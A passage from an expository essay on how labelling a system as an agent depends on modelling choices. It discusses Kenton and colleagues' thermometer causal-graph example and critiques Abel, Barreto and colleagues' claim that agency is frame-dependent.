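Even a perfect experiment labels only the variables that the modeller included. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, and the thermometer's construction determines whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the graph | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
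| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | – | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | – |

When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings. Without the blueprint, the designer seems to be choosing which thermometer to build. Without the readings, the thermometer itself becomes the aim. The three graphs are consistent because leaving out a variable changes what the remaining mechanisms mean. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the rule for building from a blueprint, but otherwise it also covers the choice of design.

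Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this applies to agency in general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that judging each of these properties requires a prior commitment, and they call these four commitments together a *reference frame*.

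A system's boundary can often be drawn in several places. For a learning program that uses a neural network, it might enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can differ between these two boundaries. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A policy that gives different actions in different states adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires a new response to the same state. The frozen mouse with a memory is a similar case.

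They argue that any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as preferring simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

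Experiments weaken this last argument. If the mouse breaks ties in a fixed order, a reward of zero everywhere gives it no reason to switch sides when the cheese moves, so a mouse that does switch has some other goal. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, without intervention, behaviour does not determine the reward. But an experimenter must still choose which changes to try, and the broken thermostat fails the test only if the experiment excludes anyone who might repair it.

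Calling the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues do, seems too strong for causal graphs. Two modellers who agree on the variables, the interventions and whether to include retraining will get the same labels from the test, and either of them can be wrong about the result. Kenton and colleagues also recommend including only variables that someone could measure and set, with values that cover every possibility without overlapping. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and principles for choosing one, to later work.
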